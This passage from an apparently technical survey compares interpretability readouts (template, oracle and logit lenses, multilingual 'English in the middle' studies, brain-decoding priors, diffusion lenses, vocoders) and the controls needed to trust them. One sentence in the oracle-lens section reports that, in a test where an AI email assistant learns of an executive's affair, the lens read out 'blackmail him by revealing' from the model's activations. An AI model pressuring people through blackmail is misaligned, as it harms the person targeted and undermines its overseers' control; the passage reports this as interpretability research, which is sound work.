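Here μ_w is the average activation for the word w, μ is the average over all words, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λI is a small constant that keeps the matrix inversion stable. The result is the direction that best separates contexts where w comes next from all other contexts, however many tokens w has.

The test used 126 multi-step prompts whose unspoken concept was one to four tokens long. The J-lens found fewer concepts as the names got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth" could not produce this change.

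The template lens also distorts what it reads. Like the tuned lens, it is fitted to predict upcoming text, and it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. A few words also ranked high on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, so Gurnee and colleagues removed them from the list.

Their second extension, the oracle lens, doesn't need a list. One language model proposes short phrases for an activation, and a second turns each phrase into a template-like vector. Training rewards the first model when a weighted sum of these vectors comes close to the activation. In a test where an AI email assistant learns of an executive's affair, the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing". On average, its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's rescaled activations. At most positions the phrases read as guesses at the upcoming text, and comments on the situation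 appear mainly at punctuation and line breaks.

### English in the middle of Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues asked whether English appears inside a model when neither the input nor the output is English. They prompted Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters using four French words and their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word to translate, such as "fleur" (花). After every layer, they applied the logit lens at the last position and recorded the probabilities of 花 and "flower". In two other tasks, the model repeated a Chinese word or filled a gap in a Chinese sentence.

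When the 80-layer model translated into Chinese, the readout was nearly uniform up to layer 40, with an entropy of 14 bits out of a possible 15. The English word dominated from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word dominated in the last ten layers. The same pattern appeared in a gap-filling task and in Mistral-7B, a model from another company.

Wendler and colleagues found that most of the activation in Llama-2's middle layers points in directions that hardly affect the token scores. They proposed that the model works with abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, not that it first produces the word "flower" and then translates it.

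Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, made the stronger claim that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. They had four newer models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. In Mandarin, it appeared for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, which was built for 23 languages, and for 71% in Gemma-2-27B, which they list as trained on English alone. In Aya and Llama-3.1-70B, English equivalents appeared often for nouns and verbs but rarely for function words.

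### How much of the English could come from the lens?

Northeastern's *Week 1*, a page from a university course on interpretability, asks students how they would rule out two other explanations: that the unembedding favors English tokens, and that the pattern comes from tokenization.

English may come first because its words are more often single tokens. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found, mostly in small English-only models, that a string gets significantly more probability as one token than when the tokenizer splits it. Wendler and colleagues controlled for this with their Chinese words by comparing words with the same number of tokens. English still came first in translation and gap-filling, so token counts can't be the whole explanation.

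Tokenizers may still affect how strong the pattern is. In the repetition task, Chinese rose together with English or ahead of it, whereas English rose first for French, German and Russian, which have fewer single-token words. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization causes this difference. Their Estonian test fits badly with that explanation, because Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers when the model copied words, even though only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token.

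Nanda raised another possibility, that English tokens have longer unembedding vectors. The score for a token with vector u, given an activation h, is

score = ‖h‖ × ‖u‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two. A long vector makes scores more extreme in both directions, and a list of the top few tokens shows only the high extremes. The effect could be large. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, the vectors have an average length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23. A token one standard deviation above the average (1.75) therefore outscores one that is equally far below it (1.29) unless the shorter vector's cosine is at least 36% higher.

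Whether English vectors are longer seems to depend on the model. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports longer vectors for languages with plenty of training data, and dividing the scores by vector length removed wrong-language tokens from the top ten of a model's final output. But it found long vectors for both English and Chinese, so length would not explain why "flower" scores higher than 花. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that less probable tokens tend to have longer vectors, which is the opposite of what Nanda's guess requires.

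The obvious control is to rank the middle-layer tokens by cosine alone and check whether "flower" still ranks first. Nobody appears to have done this for the English finding, although it needs no new training. Vector length could decide a near tie in favor of English, but it can't explain why "flower" ranks above thousands of other English tokens in the lens output. Nanda himself still thinks the model represents things in English by default.

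The remaining concern is that short tokens can belong to several languages. "An" is a word in English, French and German, and "fl" begins both "flower" and "fleur". Researchers have controlled for this fairly well. Wendler and colleagues dropped words such as the French "photographier", which starts with the same token as its English counterpart, and Schut and colleagues marked words spelled the same as in English, such as the Dutch "water". The pattern also appears in Chinese, which shares no script with English. Telling other languages apart can be harder. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compares only English with non-English tokens, because Japanese and Chinese share too many characters.

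### Tests that bypass the unembedding

These suspicions all concern the readout, so the best way around them is to find directions without using the unembedding. Schut and colleagues computed steering vectors by taking the model's activations on sentences about a topic and subtracting its activations on other sentences. Adding such a vector pushes the model toward the topic. Vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language, such as French or Mandarin.

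This is evidence that English has a special role, but it has another possible explanation. A model that has learned English best may produce cleaner vectors for English sentences, and those vectors would work better even if the model's concepts were not tied to any language.

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) supports the view that models represent concepts independently of any language. The researchers copied the last token's activation from one translation prompt, such as German to Italian, into another prompt about a different concept, such as French to Chinese. They then tracked which concept the model output and in which language.

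An intervention can also succeed without testing whether a model thinks in English. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The J-lens listed "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, 大. Swapping the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). This looks as if the model thinks in English and translates at the end.

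Suppose, though, that a word's direction is roughly a concept plus a language, as Nanda suspects. Then "big" is b + e, "long" is l + e and 大 is b + z, where e stands for English and z for Chinese. A swap moves the activation along the difference between the two directions:

(l + e) − (b + e) = l − b

Swapping one English direction for another cancels the English part they share, so a swap between two Chinese directions would make the same change. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses the concept of bigness to answer in Chinese, but it doesn't show that the model represents that concept in English.

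A lens can rank "big" far above 大 even when the activation represents bigness strongly and leans only slightly toward English. In the same sum, the two words' scores differ by h·(e − z), which doesn't depend on the concept b, and a difference of 3 makes "big" about 20 times as probable as 大.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) separated the output language from the concept. They took sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last activation of the good prompt into the bad one, one layer at a time. When the good prompt asked for English, the output switched to English from about layer 16, whether the copied activation came from the same sentence or an unrelated one. The sentence's content began to carry over at layer 17. In a reading test, copying at layer 17 raised accuracy to 71%, compared with 22% at layer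 16, while activations from unrelated questions left accuracy near chance.

The early switch alone doesn't show that English is a default, because the donor prompts in that comparison asked for English. Better evidence for a default is that a specific non-English output language was settled only at layer 24. The same order appeared in a Qwen and a Llama model.

### Shared concepts that lean toward English

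The claim about shared concepts still holds. Besides the interventions, Gurnee and colleagues found components in Claude that respond to a concept in several languages, such as "water", "água" and "eau", together with common French words. Each writes the beginning of the French word for the concept. They found these components with the J-lens, so this evidence depends on the vocabulary, but it fits a model that combines a concept with a language.

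The evidence also supports the weaker claim that models trained mostly on English lean toward it in their middle layers. The patching results make it unlikely that this lean is an artifact of the lens. Its strength varies between models, and the training mix doesn't fully explain why. Schut and colleagues found more English in Mixtral-8x22B than in Llama-3.1-70B, although both had plenty of French and German in training. Nanda expects Chinese models to use a mix of Chinese and English.

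There is little support for the literal claim that the model forms an English sentence and then translates it. English words in a readout don't even show what controls the output language. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's activations on a Spanish passage. When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

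A template lens with matching English and Chinese words would be a good next test. It gives every word a direction in the same way, whatever its token count, and never uses the unembedding. If "flower" still came before 花 in the middle layers, neither token counts nor vector lengths could explain it.

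## Image and text generators that decode brains and vision models

The lenses for language models pick tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but an image generator can produce any picture, complete with lighting and background, even when the internal state doesn't determine those details. Text and sound generators can add unsupported details in the same way. Much of the evidence on how much these generators add comes from neuroscience, where researchers try to reconstruct what a person saw or read from a brain recording.

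### From a brain scan to a picture

A volunteer looks at thousands of photographs in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. For each photograph, the scan gives one number per voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) divides the usual pipeline for reconstructing the photographs into a translator, latent features and a generator. The latent features are numbers that an artificial network computes from a photograph or its caption. The translator, often a linear regression, learns to predict these numbers from the voxel values, and the generator turns the predictions into a picture.

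Brain-Diffuser, a 2023 method, takes in about 14,000 voxels from the brain's visual areas. Its regressions predict one set of features for the rough layout of the photograph the person viewed and two sets from CLIP, a network that gives images and their matching captions similar representations. One generator produces a coarse draft from the layout features. A diffusion model, trained to turn random noise into realistic pictures step by step, then reworks the draft, guided by the CLIP features.

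The diffusion model produces a realistic image from almost any guidance because it has learned what photographs look like. Even if the scan indicates only that the volunteer saw a giraffe, the output shows a specific giraffe in specific grass, with the model filling in the details.

Viewers tend to take realism as a sign of accuracy, and Shirakawa and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why this used to be reasonable. Let T mean that a picture is true to what the person saw and R that it looks realistic:

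Pr(T|R) = Pr(R|T) Pr(T) / Pr(R)

Suppose 10% of a method's pictures are accurate, and all the accurate ones look realistic. If 1% of the inaccurate ones also look realistic, the probability that a realistic picture is accurate is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.009), or 92%. If a diffusion model makes 90% of the inaccurate pictures look realistic, the probability falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.81), or 11%, even though the method reads the brain as well as before.

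### Forty kinds of photograph

Shirakawa and colleagues tested Brain-Diffuser and a similar method, StableDiffusionReconstruction, both of which use captions in training. For comparison, they added iCNN, an older method that adjusts an image until its features in a vision network match those predicted from the brain. All three did reasonably well on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), the source of the two newer methods' best-known results.

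NSD has up to 30,000 brain samples per person, but its photographs are less varied than one might expect from a dataset that size. Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the caption features and found about 40 clusters, each of which they could describe in a word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training photographs, and often closely resembled some of them in both subject and layout.

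They then tested the methods on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test images include photographs from categories absent from training and simple artificial shapes. They paid crowd workers to write the captions that the newer methods need. Both newer methods still produced realistic pictures, but the pictures matched the originals much less closely. Even when the original was a plain geometric shape, they produced a realistic image that looked little like it. iCNN's pictures were cruder but resembled the originals on both datasets.

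Part of the explanation lies in the regression. For a new scan, a ridge regression predicts the features

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where yᵢ holds the features of training photograph i and the scan determines the weights mᵢ. Every prediction is thus a blend of features from the training set. If the training photographs form a few clusters, the blends stay close to those clusters, which Shirakawa and colleagues call output dimension collapse. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, add a qualification. With more training photographs than feature dimensions, a blend can in principle reach any point. The practical limit comes from the regression's penalty on large weights, which favors the few directions in which the training features vary most.

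Shirakawa and colleagues tested for this collapse by removing one cluster at a time from the training data, such as all the skiing photographs, and predicting features for test photographs from that cluster. The predictions fell into other clusters, and often none landed nearest the right one. In simulations, adding clusters to the training data helped, but adding more samples from the same clusters did not. The number of clusters needed grew only in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so a training set does not have to cover every kind of picture.

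A common score hides the problem. In pairwise identification, a reconstruction passes if it resembles the true picture more than it resembles another picture from the test set. With k equally common categories, a method that recovers the category perfectly and nothing else passes whenever the other picture belongs to a different category, and half the time otherwise:

accuracy = (1 − 1/k) + 0.5/k

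That is 75% for two categories and almost 99% for forty. To pass a harder test, the predicted features had to be closer to those of the true photograph than to those of any of 8,859 training photographs. Brain-Diffuser's CLIP features almost never passed, while the features that iCNN uses did moderately well.

The generator loses information too. In a test they call a recovery check, Shirakawa and colleagues gave each generator a photograph's true features instead of features decoded from brain activity. The two newer methods produced pictures with the right subject but a different appearance, so even a perfect brain decoder could not have made their reconstructions accurate. Brain-Diffuser's layout features alone produced an image close to the original, so much of the loss happened in the later steps, where CLIP features guide the redrawing.

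### Convincing pictures from shuffled data

The StableDiffusionReconstruction researchers generated five pictures for each test photograph and showed the one most similar to it. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this procedure after shuffling each voxel's values separately across the test set, so that the brain data held no information about individual photographs. Picking the best of five still gave convincing matches, even when the layout and caption features both came from shuffled data.

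Selected pictures don't give a success rate, and they may not be typical. If the generator drew one of forty equally common subjects at random, at least one of five attempts would have the right subject for 1 − (39/40)⁵, or 12%, of the photographs. Even at that low rate, a test set of several hundred photographs would supply dozens of hits for a figure. The experiment with shuffled data shows that selected pictures are no evidence of brain decoding, but it does not show that the method performs equally well on real and shuffled data. Brain-Diffuser did not select pictures this way, and StableDiffusionReconstruction later switched to showing three of five at random.

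### Pictures that people only imagine

A reconstruction of a mental image can't be checked against the image itself, because the researcher knows only what the volunteer was asked to imagine. The signal is also weaker than when the volunteer sees something. In a November 2026 review, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had scored reconstructions against an image only when volunteers imagined a picture they had memorized, never when they made up a scene.

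In published results for decoding methods trained on seen images, human raters chose between two candidates. Among the five methods that beat chance, accuracy fell by 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points from seen to imagined pictures, and the ranking changed. MindEye2 scored highest on complex scenes that people saw, at 91%, but only 65% on complex scenes they imagined, and it was at chance on imagined simple shapes.

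These scores are better evidence of decoding than a picture's realism, because the wrong candidate was also a reconstruction, made by the same method from a different brain pattern, and so had the same polish. The best method, MIRAGE, still reached 78% on imagined pictures, which is good evidence that it reads something from the brain. But if the two candidates usually showed different things, it may be reading only the kind of picture.

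Zhang and colleagues conclude that one can't tell from a good-looking reconstruction what came from the brain and what the generator filled in, and that such pictures are unsuitable as evidence of what someone remembers or intends. They also applied a ten-item reporting checklist of their own to ten studies. None met every item, and none reported a recovery check or an analysis of how the training and test images overlap. Some of the studies predate the concerns behind the checklist, and the assessment was a single pass by the checklist's creators rather than an audit.

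### BrainBits

Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, turned these worries into a measurement. They force the brain data through a bottleneck, a short list of L numbers, and see how good the pictures are for different values of L. If x is a scan, y the photograph, f the rest of the pipeline and s a similarity score, the aim is to find the compression g that does best at each size:

maximize over g: Σ s(f(g(x)), y)

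The bottleneck allows only linear compressions, in which each of the L numbers is a weighted sum of voxels, so it can't do sophisticated processing itself. In practice, it is trained to predict the generator's input features. A method that uses many independent aspects of the brain signal should keep improving as L grows, while one that relies on its prior should level off early.

The resulting curve needs a floor and a ceiling. Mayo and colleagues get the floor by training and running the pipeline on random numbers in place of brain data, which shows how well the generator scores on its prior alone. They get the ceiling by giving the generator the photograph's true features, as in the recovery check. The table gives their results for Brain-Diffuser.

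| Score | Floor | Ceiling | Share of full performance with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim (learned visual similarity) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP (similarity of content) | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM (local structure) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

Replacing the 14,000 voxels with 50 numbers preserves most of the quality, and most of the gain comes within the first 20. The 50 numbers also overlap in content, since about 16 independent directions account for 95% of their variation, compared with 2,257 for the original scans.

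The last column should be read together with the floor, which is the score for pictures made from pure noise. If the full method scores 0.80 on CLIP and the bottleneck version scores 0.76, the bottleneck version reaches 95% of the full score, but pure noise, at 0.48, would reach 60%. Measured from the floor, the bottleneck version keeps 0.28 of 0.32, or 88%, and noise keeps 0%. SSIM is a poor measure in either case, because the scores for pure noise and perfect input differ by only 0.15.

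The name BrainBits is slightly misleading because the method counts numbers, not bits. Fifty numbers at ordinary computer precision take up 1,600 bits, while naming one of forty categories takes only log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. How much information the numbers carry depends on the noise. If signal and noise are equally strong in each of 16 independent directions, the standard formula for a Gaussian channel, ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise), gives half a bit per direction. That is 8 bits in total, enough to distinguish 256 equally likely pictures. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a small bottleneck can carry more information than a picture's category.

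An early plateau also has two possible causes. The method may ignore useful information in the scan, or the scan may hold little more that a linear method could extract, since many of the 2,257 directions in the raw data could be noise. Mayo and colleagues favor the first explanation and want methods to use more of the brain. As the bottleneck widens, Brain-Diffuser keeps relying on the same part of early visual cortex instead of drawing on new regions. The extra width seems to add mainly information about object class, since brightness, contrast and edges are available even with a very narrow bottleneck.

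Mayo and colleagues also tested a method that reconstructs language from fMRI, using about 90,000 voxels. A bottleneck of 1,000 numbers recovered half of the method's performance on a measure of similarity in meaning and 20% to 26% on two measures of word overlap. These results are weak evidence that the method makes heavier use of the brain data, because the full method scores so close to its floor that there is little performance to recover, and the 1,000 numbers had an effective dimension of only 5 to 20. They warn that bottleneck sizes can be exaggerated in such cases. This method has no ceiling either, because it picks words by how well they would explain the scan and so has no features to replace with the true ones.

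### Text from noise

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is cheaper than fMRI but noisier, and several groups have reported translating EEG recordings into sentences. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a leading design on ZuCo, a collection of recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. In this design, an encoder turns the EEG for each word into a vector, and a pretrained language model, BART, writes the text.

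They trained the system on either EEG or random numbers, and tested each version on both. They also ran every test with and without teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct previous words at each step instead of its own output. The scores are BLEU-1, which measures how many of the output words also occur in the true sentence:

| Trained on | Tested on | Own previous words | Correct previous words |
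|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 |
| EEG | noise | 13.87 | 39.34 |
| noise | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 |
| noise | noise | 14.22 | 39.69 |

The system trained and tested without brain signals did slightly better than the one trained and tested on EEG. Teacher forcing had inflated the earlier results, since a language model given the sentence so far can often predict the next word. Across three language models and two selections of data, teacher forcing raised BLEU-1 by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. Without it, the EEG version's output for a lukewarm film review was "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946."

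T5, one of the three models, lost about a point when Jo and colleagues trained it on EEG and tested it on noise. The drop may mean that T5 had learned to use some real signal in the EEG, but the evidence is weak because T5 scored nearly as well when trained and tested on noise as it did when trained and tested on EEG.

Researchers in 2026 dropped teacher forcing and looked for any remaining signal. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, confirmed the result on ZuCo with eight models and attributed it to the data, because EEG for the same sentence changes from day to day. They recorded people silently recalling the same sentences 4 or 16 times over several days. They then measured the correlation between a vector predicted from the EEG and a vector for the sentence, rather than comparing words. The correlation was between 9% and 17% for real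 EEG and between 1% and 7% for noise.

One reason for caution is that the noise scores on the new dataset equal those on ZuCo to two decimals for all eight models, which would be a strange coincidence if they came from fresh tests on different sentences. A noise floor measured on one dataset is weak evidence of the floor on another. Another reason is that the training and test recordings come from different sessions with the same person, and the design repeats sentences across sessions. If test sentences occurred in training, the models may have learned to recognize familiar sentences rather than decode new ones, much as the image methods recognized familiar categories. Zhang, Bao and colleagues themselves found that the sentence a person recalled had only a small effect on how similar two recordings were.

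*Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called SEMKEY on ZuCo. SEMKEY predicts a sentence's topic, sentiment, length and predictability from the EEG, then gives these predictions to a language model along with the EEG features. Without teacher forcing, the true sentence was the closest in meaning to SEMKEY's output, out of 24 candidates, in 16.2% of cases. An older system that wrote the same sentence for every input scored 4.2%, which is chance.

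SEMKEY's score of 16.2% requires only about 2 bits of information per sentence. A decoder that knew two independent yes-or-no facts about the sentence, each true of half the sentences, and guessed among the candidates that fit would pick correctly about 16.7% of the time. Topic and sentiment are two such facts, and SEMKEY predicts them with 84% and 91% accuracy. Some of this information may not come from the brain recordings, because the encoder also receives labels for the reader and the dataset. The generated sentences contained 2.7% of the important words in the true ones, compared with 2.0% for the system that always repeats itself.

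When SEMKEY was given Gaussian noise instead of EEG, its recall of important words fell to 0.04% and it produced gibberish. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that the text depends on the brain signal. But Gaussian noise is unlike any EEG, so the language model may fail on it for that reason alone, and a fluent sentence generated from real EEG could still be mostly invented. A better test would use real EEG recorded for a different sentence, so that the input would look normal but wouldn't match the target sentence.

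### Diffusion lenses for vision models

Researchers also use diffusion models to look inside artificial networks. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) describes the Diffusion Lens, which Toker and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the text encoders of image generators. It works like the logit lens but produces a picture instead of a list of words. The lens applies the encoder's final normalization to an activation from a middle layer and passes the result straight to the diffusion model.

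Takatsuki and colleagues applied this method to the 48-layer image encoder of the generator Kandinsky 2.2. The pictures began to resemble the input around layer 30, whereas those from text encoders had made sense from the first layer. Unclear pictures from early layers are only weak evidence that the content is missing there, as is unclear output from the logit lens.

The lens did worse on attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. Many heads gave similar pictures that had little to do with the input. The Diffusion Steering Lens tries to isolate one head. It runs the encoder on random noise and records the head's output x*, then moves it toward the output x that the head gives for the real image:

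x_new = x* + α(x − x*)

It also holds all later heads and MLPs at their values for the noise image, so only the chosen head's direct effect reaches the generator. An α of 1 would restore the head's real output, but Takatsuki and colleagues use 100 because small values give noisy pictures. The picture therefore shows the head's contribution at a hundred times its normal strength, which makes a faint contribution look as definite as a strong one.

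To check the pictures, Takatsuki and colleagues pasted an object such as a flower onto photographs and had a vision-language model pick the heads whose pictures showed mainly a flower. Deleting those heads moved the encoder's output back toward the original photograph. This worked better than deleting the same number of other heads at random, and almost as well as deleting heads chosen by their measured effect. So the pictures help find the heads that matter. The test doesn't check the pictures' other details, such as the kind of flower or its background, and the researchers acknowledge that the generator can introduce artifacts.

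### Images that excite a feature

Feature visualization works in the opposite direction, searching for an input that produces an activation instead of translating an existing one. A program starts with an image, computes how each pixel affects a chosen unit, changes the pixels to excite the unit more, and repeats. Without constraints, this search tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything recognizable, so researchers add penalties that favor natural-looking results.

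Takatsuki and colleagues cite Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues' *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023) among the critics who argue that these images don't always reflect how a network actually processes its input. A toy unit shows how they can mislead. Let c measure how catlike an image is, from 0 to 5, and let n measure a fine stripe pattern that never exceeds 3 in photographs. The unit computes

c + max(0, 10(n − 3))

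On every photograph, the second term is zero and the unit is a perfect cat detector. But in an artificial image with n = 5, that term adds 20, four times as much as any cat does, so the image that excites the unit most is full of stripes. The visualization correctly shows this maximum but gives the wrong idea of what the unit does in use.

Something like this may happen in real models. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) adapted the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. For one raw channel, the search reached an activation of 14.3, above the normal range of 3 to 5, and produced images that were a jumble of fur, eyes and paws. Features from a learned dictionary gave much clearer images, including roses and human figures. But one of these clear images activated its feature at 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation, so a clear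 image isn't necessarily a typical one.

The prior also contributes heavily to these images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski start the search from a picture that the generator draws while they amplify the feature. Without this starting picture, every search they tried during calibration collapsed into noise. They also chose the penalties by eye, and they show the better of two versions for each feature. The method can still reveal things that other methods miss. One feature's images all showed strokes running from top left to bottom right, and the photographs that activated it most had different subjects but shared a diagonal composition.

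### Which controls carry over

Some of the brain-decoding controls have close counterparts for artificial networks. In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) use a test similar to the recovery check. They steer Stable Diffusion toward an image whose features match a given set, then pass the image back through the vision network and measure how far its features are from that set. An earlier decoder that had learned to generate images from features failed this test because its images, though plausible, had features far from the target.

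Shirahama and colleagues also keep the best image of each run, but their selection is harmless because they choose by distance to the features, which anyone using the decoder already has. The best of five from brain data was chosen by similarity to the true photograph, which requires knowing the answer. Even an image that matches the features well can be wrong, since different images can have similar features. One of their generated images lacks a rocking chair that was among the main objects in the original.

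For the Diffusion Steering Lens, the baseline of deleting random heads tests the choice of heads but not the content of the pictures. Szokalski and Modrzejewski compare their images across random seeds and with real examples, but they judge the results by eye. Both methods could be tested with noise as input. For the lens, one could replace x − x* with a random direction of the same length and see how often the generator still produces a clear object. BrainBits would also work here, with activations in place of voxels, and without the scanner noise that makes its results on brains hard to interpret.

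### When a prior is legitimate

None of this means that a translation layer should do without a prior. In their imagery review, Zhang and colleagues point out that one family of methods amounts to Bayesian inference, in which the best picture I for a scan x maximizes

log p(x|I) + log p(I)

The first term measures how well the picture explains the scan, and the second measures how plausible the picture is. When the scan is noisy, leaving out the second term gives worse answers. If a scan shows only that someone saw an animal, and 90% of the animals in the experiment are dogs, "dog" is the best guess. The goal of a communication aid is the correct output, so how much of the answer came from the prior matters little, as long as the prior fits the user.

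It matters more to someone who wants to learn what the brain or network contains, so the prior's share has to be known. Zhang and colleagues propose to measure it by rerunning the same pipeline on a scan from another trial:

share from the signal = (score with own scan − score with other scan) / (score with own scan − chance)

Suppose a method scores 85% on a test where chance is 50%. If it scores 50% when given scans of unrelated pictures, its entire 35-point advantage over chance depends on the brain data. If it scores 80% when given scans of other pictures from the same category, only 5 of those 35 points, or 14%, depend on the individual picture, and the rest come from recognizing the category. Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated the measure on independent data, but it needs no new recordings.

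Such a share is an average over many pictures, so it can justify trust in a method but doesn't show which details of a given picture to believe. Generating several pictures from the same scan helps somewhat, because details that change from one to the next can't come from the scan. But the prior may also produce details that stay the same, since a generator that has learned what dogs look like will give every dog a tail.

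## Vocoders and listening to audio models

People can recognize a familiar voice within seconds, so researchers who study speech models sometimes turn internal states back into sound and listen. The vocoder, the program that produces the sound, has to fill in any details the state doesn't specify. A voice that disappears from the audio may still be present in the model.

### What a vocoder has to supply

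A digital recording is a waveform, which is a list of air-pressure readings, often 16,000 or more per second. Many speech models instead work from a spectrogram, which gives the energy at each frequency in a series of short, overlapping time windows. A mel-spectrogram groups those frequencies into bands, often 80, spaced to roughly match how people hear pitch.

This description leaves out fine frequency detail within each band and the phase of each wave, which is where in its cycle the wave starts. For example, cos(t) + cos(2t) and cos(t) − cos(2t) have the same energy at the same two frequencies, but the first has a maximum of 2 and the second only 1.125. A vocoder that receives only the energies has to produce one of these waveforms, or another that fits equally well.

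The Griffin-Lim algorithm estimates a spectrogram's missing phases by a fixed procedure. It starts with a guess, builds a waveform, recomputes the spectrogram, keeps the new phases, restores the original energies and repeats. A neural vocoder instead learns from recordings what sound usually goes with a spectrogram. One version of BigVGAN, a widely used neural vocoder, turns each spectrogram frame of 80 numbers into 256 audio samples. Other vocoders start from discrete sound units, each of which is the index of the cluster that a speech model's state falls into.

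Inventing the phase does little harm to a voice. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomized the phase of recordings and kept the energies. Two speaker-recognition models still separated same-speaker recordings from different-speaker ones, by 82% and 77% of the original margin. When the paper kept the phase and randomized the energies, the margin vanished.

Unlike a vocoder, an audio codec has a decoder trained together with an encoder, which compresses the waveform into tokens for the decoder. Many codecs do this in stages, with a first codebook supplying the entry closest to the sound, a second encoding the remaining error, and so on. Eight codebooks of 1,024 entries each give 80 bits per time step. Codecs can also rely heavily on what their decoders have learned. BigCodec, for example, stores speech at 1.04 kilobits per second, compared with 256 for uncompressed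 16-bit audio at 16,000 samples per second.

### Speech from every layer of a recognizer

In *What Does a Network Layer Hear?*, Li, Yuan and Lee (2019) synthesized speech from the layers of speech-to-text models. Their main model had four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the spectrogram, followed by five LSTM layers, which carry information forward and backward in time. They trained one version on 100 hours of clean speech and a second, "robust" version with noise added.

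For each layer studied, a small network was trained to rebuild the original mel-spectrogram from the layer's states. It processed one frame at a time so that it couldn't use neighboring frames to fill gaps. The Griffin-Lim algorithm then converted the rebuilt spectrogram into a waveform.

They used a speaker-verification system, which judges whether two recordings come from the same person, to measure how much of the voice survived. Its equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects pairs equally often. Guessing gives 50%, and the original recordings gave 3.34%.

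| Layer | Clean speech, robust recognizer | Noise as loud as speech, robust recognizer | Same noise, ordinary recognizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 4.4% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.2% | 28.6% | 29.8% |
| LSTM 1 | 16.5% | 31.5% | 37.7% |
| LSTM 3 | 30.0% | 34.9% | 44.6% |
| LSTM 5 | 48.1% | 46.2% | 48.1% |

By the last layer, the system could barely tell speakers apart, and people did no better. When people heard two reconstructed speakers and had to match a third clip to one of them, their errors also rose sharply after the first LSTM layer.

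To study noise, Li and colleagues used STOI, a speech-enhancement score that estimates how intelligible audio is by comparing it with a clean recording. The score fell with depth for both recognizers, but from the first LSTM layer onward the robust one scored higher, by a growing margin. In one example with piano music in the background, the piano was mostly gone from the robust recognizer's reconstruction at that layer but still present in the ordinary recognizer's.

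### A lost voice or an average one

The reconstruction network was trained to minimize the absolute difference between its output and the true spectrogram, so when it can't determine which of several values is correct, its best output is the median. Suppose that for one vowel, a frequency band has an energy of 2 for 60% of speakers and 6 for the other 40%. The network does best by outputting 2 for everyone whether the layer has dropped the speaker's identity or still holds it in a form the network can't use, so the audio is the same in both cases.

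Partial information disappears too. A state might raise the probability of the second group from 40% to 49%, and the best output would still be 2.

The listeners heard the same audio as the verification system, so the listening test makes a quirk of that system less likely but doesn't make a fault in the synthesis any less likely. The first layer's error, however, was only about one percentage point above that of the original recordings. Griffin-Lim is the same for every layer, so it can't by itself explain an error of 48%. This leaves the recognizer's states and the network that reads them as possible causes.

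Comparing the two recognizers also gives stronger evidence than either column alone. The synthesis method was the same for both, so the gap of almost ten points in loud noise at the third LSTM layer probably reflects a real difference between their states.

### Three controls

The first control is copy synthesis, which passes the original audio through the same vocoder but not through the model. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (2021) reports that this changes verification errors on genuine speech only slightly, with either Griffin-Lim or a neural vocoder. In *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), BigVGAN resynthesized recordings of 200 speakers, and 98% to 100% of them still matched their own real voice best.

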